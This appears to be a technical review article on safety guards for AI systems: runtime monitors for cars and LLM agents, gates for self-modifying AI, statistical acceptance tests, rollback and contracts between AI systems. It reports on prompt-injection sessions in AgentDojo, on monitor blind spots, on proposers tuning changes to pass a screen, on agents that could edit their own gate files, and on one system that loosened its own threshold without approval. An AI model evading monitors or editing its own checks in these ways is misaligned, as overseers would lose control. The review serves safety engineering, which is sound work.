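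For the car, h can be d − v²/10, the distance left over after a full stop. Ignoring delays, and with α at 0.5 per second, the condition at 20 m/s forbids any acceleration at 80 m. It requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at 60 m and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. A basic Simplex guard would do nothing until 40 m and then brake as hard as possible.

Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions make smooth corrections that change as little as possible. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticises barrier functions for chattering, in which commands switch rapidly, and for the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. It favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and tight deadlines. Both views can be right, because a correction that is smooth in the equations may not be smooth on a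 computer that updates it at intervals.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has a guard of this kind, with the pilot as the untrusted component. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since autumn 2014, takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At the third call the system took over, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

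This is a favourable case for a guard. The ground doesn't move, so a stored terrain map can replace a camera, and one recovery manoeuvre fits almost every situation. But pilots fly low on purpose, so the system has to act late enough not to interfere. One rescue shows that it can do this in service, but is little evidence of how often the system fails or takes over unnecessarily.

### Guard the AI or assure it?

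Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe two views on how to make AI systems safe. On the dependability view, engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They lack this for large neural networks, so safety should depend on a guard instead. On the trustworthiness view, engineers should build confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guards but treat the two views as ends of a spectrum, with practical systems somewhere in between.

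A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is an easy case for the dependability view, because conventional navigation can check its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is much harder, because its guard must locate other vehicles and pedestrians, and the best methods for this use machine learning. A rule such as "keep d above 56 m" is still simple, but the system that measures d may be as complex as anything in the car.

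The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how faulty perception can make a guard ineffective. The car's sensors first detected a pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. At 20 m/s, a car would travel 112 m in that time, twice the distance the guard in the braking example needs. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would not have braked if it relied on those predictions.

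One solution is a guard with simple perception of its own, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Critics object that this covers too few dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Defenders reply that accidents have many causes but only a few possible last-second responses, essentially braking and swerving. A small set of verified guards might then be enough, if engineers can show that the set always chooses the right response.

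Two learned systems that check each other may fail together, because a scene that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If each fails once in 10,000 encounters and their failures are independent, both fail once in 100 million. But if the second misses just one in 20 of the cases that the first misses, both fail once in 200,000. Bloomfield and Rushby share Butler and Finelli's doubts about establishing independence, so they give a second learned system only modest credit.

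Their preferred design seems a sound use of that modest credit. They borrow it from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system corrects most problems before the emergency shutdown has to act. In a car, a learned safety system would intervene early and gently, with a simple verified guard behind it. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The simple guard can't identify the object and would brake hard at the last moment. The learned safety system could change lanes earlier. It has to be reliable enough to make emergency braking rare, but not reliable enough to guarantee safety.

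Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several simple guards for different driving conditions, for example radar with emergency braking in traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. An assured detector would choose between them. This approach is credible only if recognising the driving conditions is much easier than recognising everything on the road.

A guard is therefore simpler than the component it guards when a few measurable quantities determine safety and a reliable fallback exists, as with the sorted list and the F-16. A guard that needs learned perception may be only partly simpler, or not simpler at all. It may only need to detect that something is there, without identifying it, but nobody yet knows how to assure even that to a high standard. Similarly, verification survives updates to the component only if the guard works in every state the component can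 reach. A guard that works only most of the time has to be tested again with each new version, because retraining the component can leave the guard with fewer but harder emergencies, as Terrosi and colleagues found in their driving simulations.

### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed approach called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the stack, they help to interpret scenes, draft specifications and propose plans, but they don't control the vehicle directly. They write their results into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects and their relations that other programs can check. Engineers test the system against written requirements and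 formally verify the parts that are simple enough. At runtime, a Simplex layer monitors a learned controller and can switch to a verified one.

This combines both sides of the dispute, since the AI components get tests and contracts and the guard limits the damage if those prove insufficient. But the design still depends on perception. Zheng and colleagues accept that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions inevitably introduce errors into the world model. They want components to report "unknown" when an assumption fails, which helps only if the component can detect the failure. The stack is a research agenda, and its value will depend on how well engineers can build that detection.

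### Guards for software agents

An AI agent that moves money or edits databases may have no safe state to stop in, whereas a car can usually brake to a stop and stay there safely. If a guard halts the agent after it has deleted an old database but before it has restored the copy, the halt causes harm. Designers also have no equation of motion from which to compute a recoverable set, and some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible. Most guards for agents therefore check each action just before the agent carries it out.

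*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a bank transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or prompt the language model to reconsider.

In one test, an agent received 750 requests for risky code and tried to run a program in 422 cases. Of these programs, 58 didn't contain the requested risk. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91 per cent. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, about one in six. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, and every request was risky, so the test doesn't measure how the rules would handle unforeseen risks or how often they would interrupt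 ordinary work.

A second test, with a household robot, did include safe tasks. The rules prevented every hazardous outcome in ten categories, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with the 10 to 25 seconds the agents needed for a task.

Language models can also write the rules, with mixed results. Rules by OpenAI's o1 caught 87 per cent of risky code, but one rule for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another made a car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance only from about 7 m/s, so at higher speeds the rule triggers when the car is already outside the recoverable set. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports a benchmark in which language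 models translated plain-English requirements into a formal planning language. Only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the right meaning.

### Rules about history, and their false alarms

Many actions are safe or dangerous depending on what came before. Temporal logic can express this. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use rules such as

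□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rule demands that someone has approved every destructive action beforehand. Four similar rules cover payments, sending data out, switching off protections and changing settings.

Kekatos and colleagues ran these rules over recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains planted instructions. The general rules fired in 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also in 36 of 123 sessions without an attack, or 29.3 per cent (95 per cent interval: 22.0 to 37.8). For banking tasks alone, the rate without an attack was 79.2 per cent. Rules that also consider who receives the money or the message did better:

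| Rule | Harmless sessions flagged | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five general rules, all tasks | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | 70.1% |
| Banking: any payment | 11 of 25 (44.0%) | 79.2% |
| Banking: payment to an unfamiliar payee | 6 of 25 (24.0%) | 70.0% |
| Office work: any data sent out | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 42.5% |
| Office work: email to an unfamiliar recipient | 5 of 46 (10.9%) | 39.2% |

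The narrower rule removed 75 alarms and added none across 700 harmless banking sessions with various language models. The improvement is therefore not just chance, even though the samples are small.

If one session in 1,000 contained a successful attack, the five general rules would raise about 400 false alarms for every real one. Kekatos and colleagues accept that this is too many for automatic blocking, and suggest using the rules to select sessions for human review.

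The 29.3 per cent false-alarm rate doesn't apply to agent monitors in general, because the user in AgentDojo gives only one instruction. The recordings therefore contain no approvals, and every risky type of action breaks the rule. A deployed agent could ask for approval, so the figure is closer to a measure of how often it would have to ask. In another benchmark, where agents must obtain confirmation before making changes, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 sessions. That benchmark contains no attacks, so we can't tell from it how well the rules would separate good sessions from bad ones.

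*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that any monitor that cannot distinguish a safe history from an unsafe one must either allow both or block both, so it will misjudge one of them. More precise logic doesn't help if the record lacks the information needed to tell the two apart.

Monitors can do much better with richer records. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors, which check places, the order and timing of events, and the meaning of text. In the main example, an agent plans a medical evacuation flight under a protective marking, but a note in the cargo list mentions ammunition. Detecting the violation requires combining the aircraft's route, the earlier grant of the marking and the note. In simulation, the combined monitors prevented every attack and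 raised no false alarms, and four in five of the episodes with a refusal still ended in a permitted way. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the scenarios for these missions, so a monitor for everyday office work would probably do less well.

Precision also matters when data change while an agent is planning. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares guards that make a final check when an agent writes to a database. Suppose an agent plans to publish a validated data snapshot, but another program first adds an audit note. The note raises the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18 but leaves the snapshot fit to publish. One guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, a second if the version number has changed, and a third only if the snapshot no longer meets the conditions for publishing.

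In 1,600 tests with harmless changes, the first guard blocked every write, the second blocked 80 per cent and the third blocked none. None of the three allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified. The third took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. But it protects only against hazards the researchers listed, and it stopped none of five others outside its stated conditions. The first guard needs no such list, but it blocks too much.

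### What an agent monitor can guarantee

Ferrando also proves that a monitor prevents all unsafe effects, as its rules define them, if four conditions hold:

- Every action that has an effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back.
- The system handles actions one at a time, so that the monitor's record is up to date.
- The monitor rejects every unsafe action before the system releases it.
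- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, always blocks the action.

The proof starts with an empty history, which is safe. A blocked action doesn't change the history, and an action that the monitor allows keeps it safe. The conditions are harder to meet than they look, because many systems carry out several actions at once, and a status report from another company's agent arrives too late for the monitor to block the action it describes.

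The fourth condition makes the monitor "fail-closed", meaning that the agent has to wait if the monitor crashes or runs out of time. A "fail-open" monitor would let the action through, which keeps the agent working but loses the guarantee. Waiting is probably the better choice for a payment, but when an agent is restoring a hospital's computer system, a long wait may do more harm than the action would.

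Ferrando also distinguishes what an agent attempts from what takes effect. Suppose an agent requests a payment without approval, the monitor blocks it, and the user then approves it. If the monitor records only that the agent broke a rule, it may block the agent forever. To let the approved payment through, the monitor must check the new request against what has actually happened, while a separate log stores the blocked attempt for later review.

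Even a monitor that meets all four conditions guarantees only that certain actions won't happen, not that the agent will finish its task. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they often turned to another unsafe action after a block. This is a single study, and the review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, but the result is still a reason to measure a guard by how many tasks end safely and correctly, as well as by how many actions it blocks.

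## Deciding which self-modifications to accept

A runtime guard limits the damage a changed component can do, while an update gate accepts or rejects a proposed change before it is installed. The change might be a new prompt, a code patch or new network weights. A gate can err by accepting a harmful change or by rejecting a helpful one. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a harmful change, so a low rate of harmful acceptances means little unless the gate also lets improvements through.

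The chance of accepting at least one harmful change grows over repeated updates, just as the chance of a false alarm grows when a monitor runs a new test every day. If an acceptance test passes 5 per cent of harmful changes, and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of 100 harmful changes is 0.994. A system that proposes one harmful change an hour reaches 100 in just over four days.

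Many self-improving agents use a cruder rule, keeping any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that rewrote their own prompts, scoring every version on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of 120 problems, 72 to 100 per cent of those changes brought no gain, and the most fragile model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

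### A candidate that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate can, in general, accept every improvement and reject everything else. They treat agents as programs and give a program a score of 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and a score of 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program p and a candidate q, and it must always halt with a yes or a no. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

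Suppose a gate is both, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Now take a candidate q that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

The program q contains its own description, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement, so it is not complete. The gate therefore cannot be both sound and complete.

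Letting the gate make random choices doesn't avoid the problem, even if it only has to be right two times in three. A deterministic program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and compute the probability of acceptance, which would make it the perfect gate that the proof rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Asking the gate only to pick one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because the list can contain a similar trap.

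Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single accept-or-reject decision, their theorem is close to one that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Their theorem rules out a universal gate but not a useful gate for a particular system, and it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person.

Completeness is the easiest premise to give up, because a gate doesn't need to accept every improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. Such a gate is sound if its proof system is sound. It misses infinitely many improvements, partly because showing that program q beats program p can require a proof that p never stops. That loss is acceptable if enough provable improvements remain. For large neural networks, the more serious obstacle is that engineers can prove very little about them.

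In practice, too, a proposer that learns from past decisions which changes pass a screen can optimise its changes to pass without making them better.

### The measured score can rise while the true score falls

The theorem depends on programs that may run for any length of time. If engineers limit each program to T steps and consider a fixed number of candidates, a gate can simulate them all and accept exactly those that raise the measured score. The trick candidate fails because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

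This restores the guarantee for the measured score only. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
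| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one correct answer and loses another that was correct but slow. The gate applies its own standard without error and accepts all five updates. The same construction works for any even number of tasks and always halves the true score by the end.

The chain is artificial, but it doesn't depend on trickery by the proposer, and benchmarks ordinarily have time limits. A coding agent that skips slow, thorough checks to finish on time would make the same trade-off. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which reveals the loss, but only after the system has used the worse versions. They leave open how fast the gap can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

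### Scrivens's ceiling

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) states two conditions that a gate would have to meet to keep accepting improvements forever while the total risk stays finite. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a harmful change at step n, and τₙ the probability that it accepts a good one. The sum of all δₙ must be finite and the sum of all τₙ infinite.

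A gate can meet the first condition by becoming stricter, for example with δₙ = 0.01/n², but then it rejects more good changes. Scrivens proves that the two conditions conflict if good and harmful changes overlap in the features the gate examines and δₙ falls like n⁻ᵖ for some p > 1. The proof doesn't cover some risk schedules that fall more slowly, so Scrivens also derives a ceiling for any finite number of steps.

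In its simplest form, the gate sees one number for each change. The numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for both groups, and the average is Δ higher for good changes than for harmful ones. A total risk budget B, spread evenly over N steps, allows a false acceptance rate of B/N at each step. The most good changes the gate can accept is then

N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For N = 10⁶, B = 1 and Δ = 1, Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087. So a gate that would accept only one harmful change in a million, on average, can accept at most about 87 good changes in a million.

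That ceiling rises steeply with Δ, from about 2,900 at Δ = 2 to 40,000 at Δ = 3 and 600,000 at Δ = 5. More testing can raise Δ. If each test separates good from harmful changes by one standard deviation, the average of 25 independent tests separates them by five. The ceiling is therefore severe for a gate that judges each change on a small, fixed amount of evidence, and much less so for one that can keep testing. But Scrivens reports separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, where reaching Δ = 5 would take thousands of independent tests per change. Tests that share a blind spot are also not independent, so adding more of them does not give the same gain.

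### The verifier on the other side of the comparison

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rest on verification, not classification. The proposed verifier starts from a set of parameters that engineers have already shown to be safe with a margin m. Let L be the most that the safety measure can change per unit of distance between parameter settings. Every setting closer than

r = m / L

is then safe. The gate computes the distance and accepts the change if it is below r. If L is correct, the gate never accepts a harmful change.

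Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, and the verifier accepted 35.2 per cent of good changes.

Fifty passes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent, so the claim of zero errors depends on L. Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five. Random directions can easily miss the worst one in 147,456 dimensions, and a system that searches for improvements doesn't move at random. The estimate gives a radius of about 97, which Scrivens capped at 2.53. Eight of 100 changes outside the ball broke the limit, and if any of them lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimated L was too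 low. Scrivens also derives formulas for L that avoid estimation, but for a network of GPT-2's size they allow only about 3.5 fine-tuning steps.

The safety property is narrow, because a model could start giving dangerous advice without its perplexity on ordinary text doubling. The benefit from repeated modifications is also limited, because every accepted version lies in the same small ball around the original. Going further requires somebody to verify a new starting point.

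Scrivens compares the classifier's ceiling of 87 with 500,000 accepted changes for the verifier. The second figure is half of N, a fraction the paper doesn't derive. The rate from the GPT-2 test would give 352,000. More importantly, the two gates use different information. The verifier also sorts changes into two groups, and if it is sound, no harmful change lies inside the ball. A classifier that measured the same distance could sort changes the same way, and the ceiling's assumption of overlap would no longer hold for it. The verifier's advantage comes from knowing a region that is safe throughout. The comparison is a good argument for finding such regions, but it doesn't show how to find them for properties that matter more than perplexity.

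### An anytime-valid test in four steps

For most changes to AI agents, engineers have test results and no proof. An anytime-valid test lets a gate look at the results after every task and stop as soon as they are convincing, without raising the risk of a false acceptance. ZayxShawn uses a simple version:

1. Run the current version and the candidate on the same task. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the task.
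2. Start with a balance of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 each time only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 each time only the current version is right.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as the balance reaches 20.
4. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

The test works like a bet that starts with one dollar. Each counted task multiplies the balance by 1.5 if the candidate wins and by 0.5 if it loses, and the test accepts the candidate if the balance reaches 20 dollars. A candidate that is no better than the current version has at most an even chance of winning each counted task, so the balance doesn't grow on average (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1). The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, so the probability of accepting such a candidate is at most 5 per cent, no matter when the test stops.

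Eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss, are enough for a change to pass. When ZayxShawn hid one large, real improvement among noisy proposals, this gate accepted only that one. The rule that keeps any change with a higher score also accepted false improvements, which made up 30 to 42 per cent of its accepted changes.

The test is much worse at detecting small gains. A candidate that wins 60 per cent of the counted tasks is clearly better, but its balance tends to shrink because a loss reduces the balance by a larger factor than a win increases it. With these multipliers, the balance tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63 per cent of the counted tasks. With smaller bets, such as multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the 60 per cent candidate typically passes after about 150 counted tasks.

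### One error budget for the whole run

A 5 per cent limit for each candidate still allows the 0.994 from the start of the section. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, instead share one error budget δ among all the candidates a system will ever test. The kth candidate gets

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), successive terms cancel and the total over an endless run is exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests don't have to be independent.

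The requirements get stricter as the run goes on. In the betting test, the first candidate now needs a balance of 40, which it can reach with ten straight wins. The hundredth needs a balance of 202,000, which it can reach with 31 straight wins.

Wu and colleagues show that if the strength of the evidence for each decision has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite, so the system eventually stops improving. This fits Scrivens's result. But the gate can collect more evidence over time, and the amount it needs grows slowly. By Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple fixed-size test, a 90 per cent chance of accepting a candidate that is ten points better requires about 2,400 test items for the first candidate and about 9,900 for the millionth.

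The shared budget is not always the better choice. In simulations with four settings and 2,000 runs in each, 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs with the shared budget accepted at least one change that brought no improvement, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of runs with a separate 5 per cent test for each candidate. But the shared budget needed more testing and led to a worse final system in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference.

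A looser budget limits the expected share of harmful updates among those accepted. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested one on question answering and programming with two language models. It cut the share of accepted updates that made the agent worse to 2.78 per cent, from 45.59 per cent under the rule that accepts any update with a higher score. Its final scores were also higher than those of other statistical gates. Reusing test questions makes later candidates look better than they are, and the guarantee assumes that the engineer has set a large enough correction for this. This budget seems reasonable for prompt edits that a later update can repair, but the stricter budget is the right one if a single bad update could cause permanent harm.

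### Small losses that the average hides

A gate that compares each update only with the current version can let an ability disappear over many updates, even if every comparison is correct. If the gate allows each type of task to get up to 5 points worse per update as long as the average rises, one type can be 50 points worse after ten updates. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) prevents this by also comparing each type's score with its score at the start of the run. This limits the total loss to 5 points plus an allowance for measurement error, no matter how many updates the gate accepts.

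They tested several gates on a small language model that rewrote one prompt for six types of mathematical task. Without a check on each type, at least one type fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. In one of those 13 runs, a single edit raised the average score from 39 to 61 per cent but lowered the geometry score from 29 to 8 per cent. When the gate checked each type against its starting score, or against its best score so far, no type fell that far in any of 30 runs.

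Later edits had repaired all these losses by the end of the 13 runs, so an engineer who tested only the final prompt would have missed them. When people use a system while it changes, the intermediate versions matter as much as the last. The protective check against the starting score reduced the average improvement from 44 points to 37.

Checking against the current version alone caused no such loss in 15 runs, but each run included only about four accepted edits. In longer simulations with strongly conflicting task types, the same check led to the loss of a task type in 20 to 58 per cent of runs.

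These gates do not protect properties that nobody measures. Hamm and Zhang give the example of a system with several safeguards against the same failure. An update that removes one safeguard changes no score, so every gate of this kind could accept it, and it would then take one fewer fault to cause an accident.

### Self-Evolving Agents on 52 programming tasks

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a programming agent. The underlying language model stays frozen, but the agent may change the software around it, such as its instructions, tools and step limits, and a small component that chooses between strategies. Each decision produces a certificate that records the result and how much of the error budget the decision used.

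Such a budget is easy to miscalculate. Sengupta points out that one natural-looking schedule, δ / (2k log²(k + 1)), adds up to 1.69 times the intended total, and corrects it with a larger divisor.

On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with GPT-5.5. Sengupta switched off the anytime-valid gate on changes to the agent's software in those runs, so the gains are not evidence for the gate. The gate has to run the old and new versions side by side, and one round took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the rest of the system.

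When Sengupta ran that gate alone with GPT-5.5, it accepted no changes. This left the agent with the same configuration as the control, which had solved 29 tasks, yet the agent solved 36. That seven-task difference between two runs of one configuration is larger than either of the reported gains. Across the GPT-5.5 experiments, every configuration solved the same 17 tasks and failed the same 10. If the other 25 were coin flips, the difference between two identical runs would have a standard deviation of 3.5 tasks. Sengupta acknowledges that the results come from single runs and leaves open whether the guarantees, which other researchers proved for fixed environments, still hold when an agent produces its own training data. The design may well be useful, but one run per configuration on 52 tasks is too little evidence to tell.

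### Release gates and fixed boundaries

In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) applies a stricter form of ordinary software testing. Developers write the acceptance tests for a new capability before they write the capability, and every release must also pass all the earlier tests. Some rules must hold in every release, such as the rule that no action takes effect without a single-use permission from a central control program.

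A program checks this rule in all 291 states of a small model of the system. Soni also runs the checker on deliberately broken models to make sure that it can detect violations. In one of them, actions could bypass the control program, and the checker found the violation in four steps. These tests take little effort, guard against a checker that approves everything, and could easily be added to other gates.

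The system may propose changes to its own policy, but only in a format that can express thresholds and blocked categories, not changes to the gate. A change that makes the policy stricter can take effect automatically after passing the tests, while one that loosens it needs a person's approval. In one case, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. The distinction is sensible where blocking an action does little harm, but a stricter policy is not always safer, and neither is a fail-closed monitor.

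In a later test, the system improved a small model's accuracy from 20 to 70 per cent. It rejected one candidate that was more confident but no more accurate, and another that was less accurate. Soni built the system, wrote the tests and graded the results. The exhaustive checks cover small models of the logic, not the full program or its learned parts.

All these designs need a modification boundary, which separates what the system may change from what it may not. Wu and colleagues protect the evaluator, the confirmation data, the acceptance test and the record of the error budget, because a system that could edit any of them could make a bad update pass. If an agent can run commands on the computer that stores its gate, the boundary holds only if the operating system enforces it. Soni's restricted format would offer no protection if the agent could also edit the gate's files directly.

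The boundary also limits how long a guarantee lasts. If engineers replace the evaluator, or if drift changes the tasks, earlier acceptances don't show that the system is improving by the new standard. Engineers then have to revise the safety argument as well.

### What a rollback can undo

Gates will sometimes accept a harmful change, so engineers also need a way to undo it. Soni's system records where each accepted change came from and must be able to reverse it in a single step. Restoring the main file may not be enough. In an image-recognition experiment, Wu and colleagues saved the state of the training algorithm along with the network's weights, because later updates depended on both. An agent's memory also needs to be restored if the faulty version has written to it. The error budget, however, should not be restored, because the system could then restart and retry a bad update until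 it passed by luck.

A rollback doesn't undo what the system did while the modification was active. It can't recall an email or a payment, and Wu and colleagues add that it doesn't recover the computing time spent or the improvements the system might have found on another path. How much harm remains depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices the fault. If a faulty version handles 1,000 requests a day and gets one in 100 wrong, it produces about ten bad results if the fault is found after a day and about 300 if it is found after a month. Engineers can reduce that number by giving a new version only a small share of the requests at first, but they then also gather evidence about it more slowly.

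## Combining guarantees across several AI systems

When several AI systems work together, the guarantees of each depend partly on the others. A rollback can undo a change that a system made to itself, but not a change that another company made to a system it works with.

In 1998, the systems engineer Mark Maier proposed two conditions that distinguish a system of systems from a single large system. The parts must be operationally independent, meaning that each would still do useful work if separated from the others. They must also be managerially independent, meaning that each has an owner who runs and changes it for their own purposes. A system of AI systems is a group of AI systems that meets both conditions. A car's camera network, planner and brakes meet neither. Five hundred delivery robots that one company runs and updates together are only operationally independent. Two robots from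 different companies that share a hospital corridor meet both conditions.

Who can write the requirements depends on whether anyone has authority over the whole system. Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, point out that a car maker can start from safety goals for the whole car and divide them among its components. Nobody has that authority over all the connected cars and traffic signals from different makers that share a road, and nobody can list every combination in which they will meet. Each owner can only state what its system needs from the others and what it offers them.

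### Two robots and a doorway

Such a statement is a contract, like the radar maker's guarantee in the emergency braking system. Suppose two robots, A and B, share a doorway wide enough for only one. They can't see into it from the corridor, so they take turns by the clock. A has the first 20 seconds, B has the next 20, and so on. Crossing takes 15 seconds if the way is clear, but a robot that meets the other inside may get stuck.

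| Robot | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A | B is outside during A's turns | A is outside during B's turns |
| B | A is outside during B's turns | B is outside during A's turns |

Both robots also assume that nothing else blocks the doorway. Composing the contracts means working out what the pair guarantees together and what it still needs from its environment. Each robot guarantees what the other assumes about it, so together they guarantee that they are never inside at the same time. The hospital only has to keep the doorway free of other obstacles.

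An owner can replace a system without asking the other owners if the new system's contract refines the old one. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) explain in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that one contract refines another if it accepts every environment the other accepts and promises at least as much. If a new version of A clears the doorway five seconds earlier and can also get past a pallet, its contract refines the old one. If a new version clears the doorway ten seconds earlier but needs someone to hold the door open, its contract does not refine the old one, because it assumes more about the environment.

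### When circular promises hold

Each robot's promise relies on the other's, but the argument is not circular because each robot depends only on the other having kept its promise up to that point. Both robots start outside, whether or not either promise holds. B doesn't move before its turn, so A finds the doorway clear and leaves before B's turn begins. B then finds the doorway clear, and the same reasoning applies to each later turn.

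Without the order in time, the reasoning would not show that either robot keeps its promise. Suppose the contracts required only that A keep its promise over the whole day if B does, and vice versa. Both robots could then break their promises without violating their contracts. Under the composition rule that Damera and colleagues use, the combined contract would assume that at least one robot keeps its promise, which nothing outside the pair can ensure.

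Damera and colleagues use the order of events to assign blame. They count a failure against a component only if its assumption held up to and including the moment of failure. If B stays too long, and A then gets stuck and overruns its own turn, both have violated their guarantees, but only B is at fault.

Even sound promises not to do something can leave the work undone. If A promises to cross only after B has crossed, and B promises the reverse, both wait forever without breaking a promise. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore puts two limits on a system's behaviour:

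L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

L_min contains everything the system must be able to do, L_system everything it can do, and L_max everything it is allowed to do. Two robots that never enter the doorway stay within L_max but can't do what L_min requires.

### Working out a newcomer's contract

Damera and colleagues calculate a new component's contract from the contracts of the whole system and the neighbouring components. The new component may assume whatever the system assumes and whatever its neighbours guarantee. It must guarantee what the system guarantees and preserve the conditions its neighbours assume. An engineer who writes the contract directly may describe the component's task but omit those conditions.

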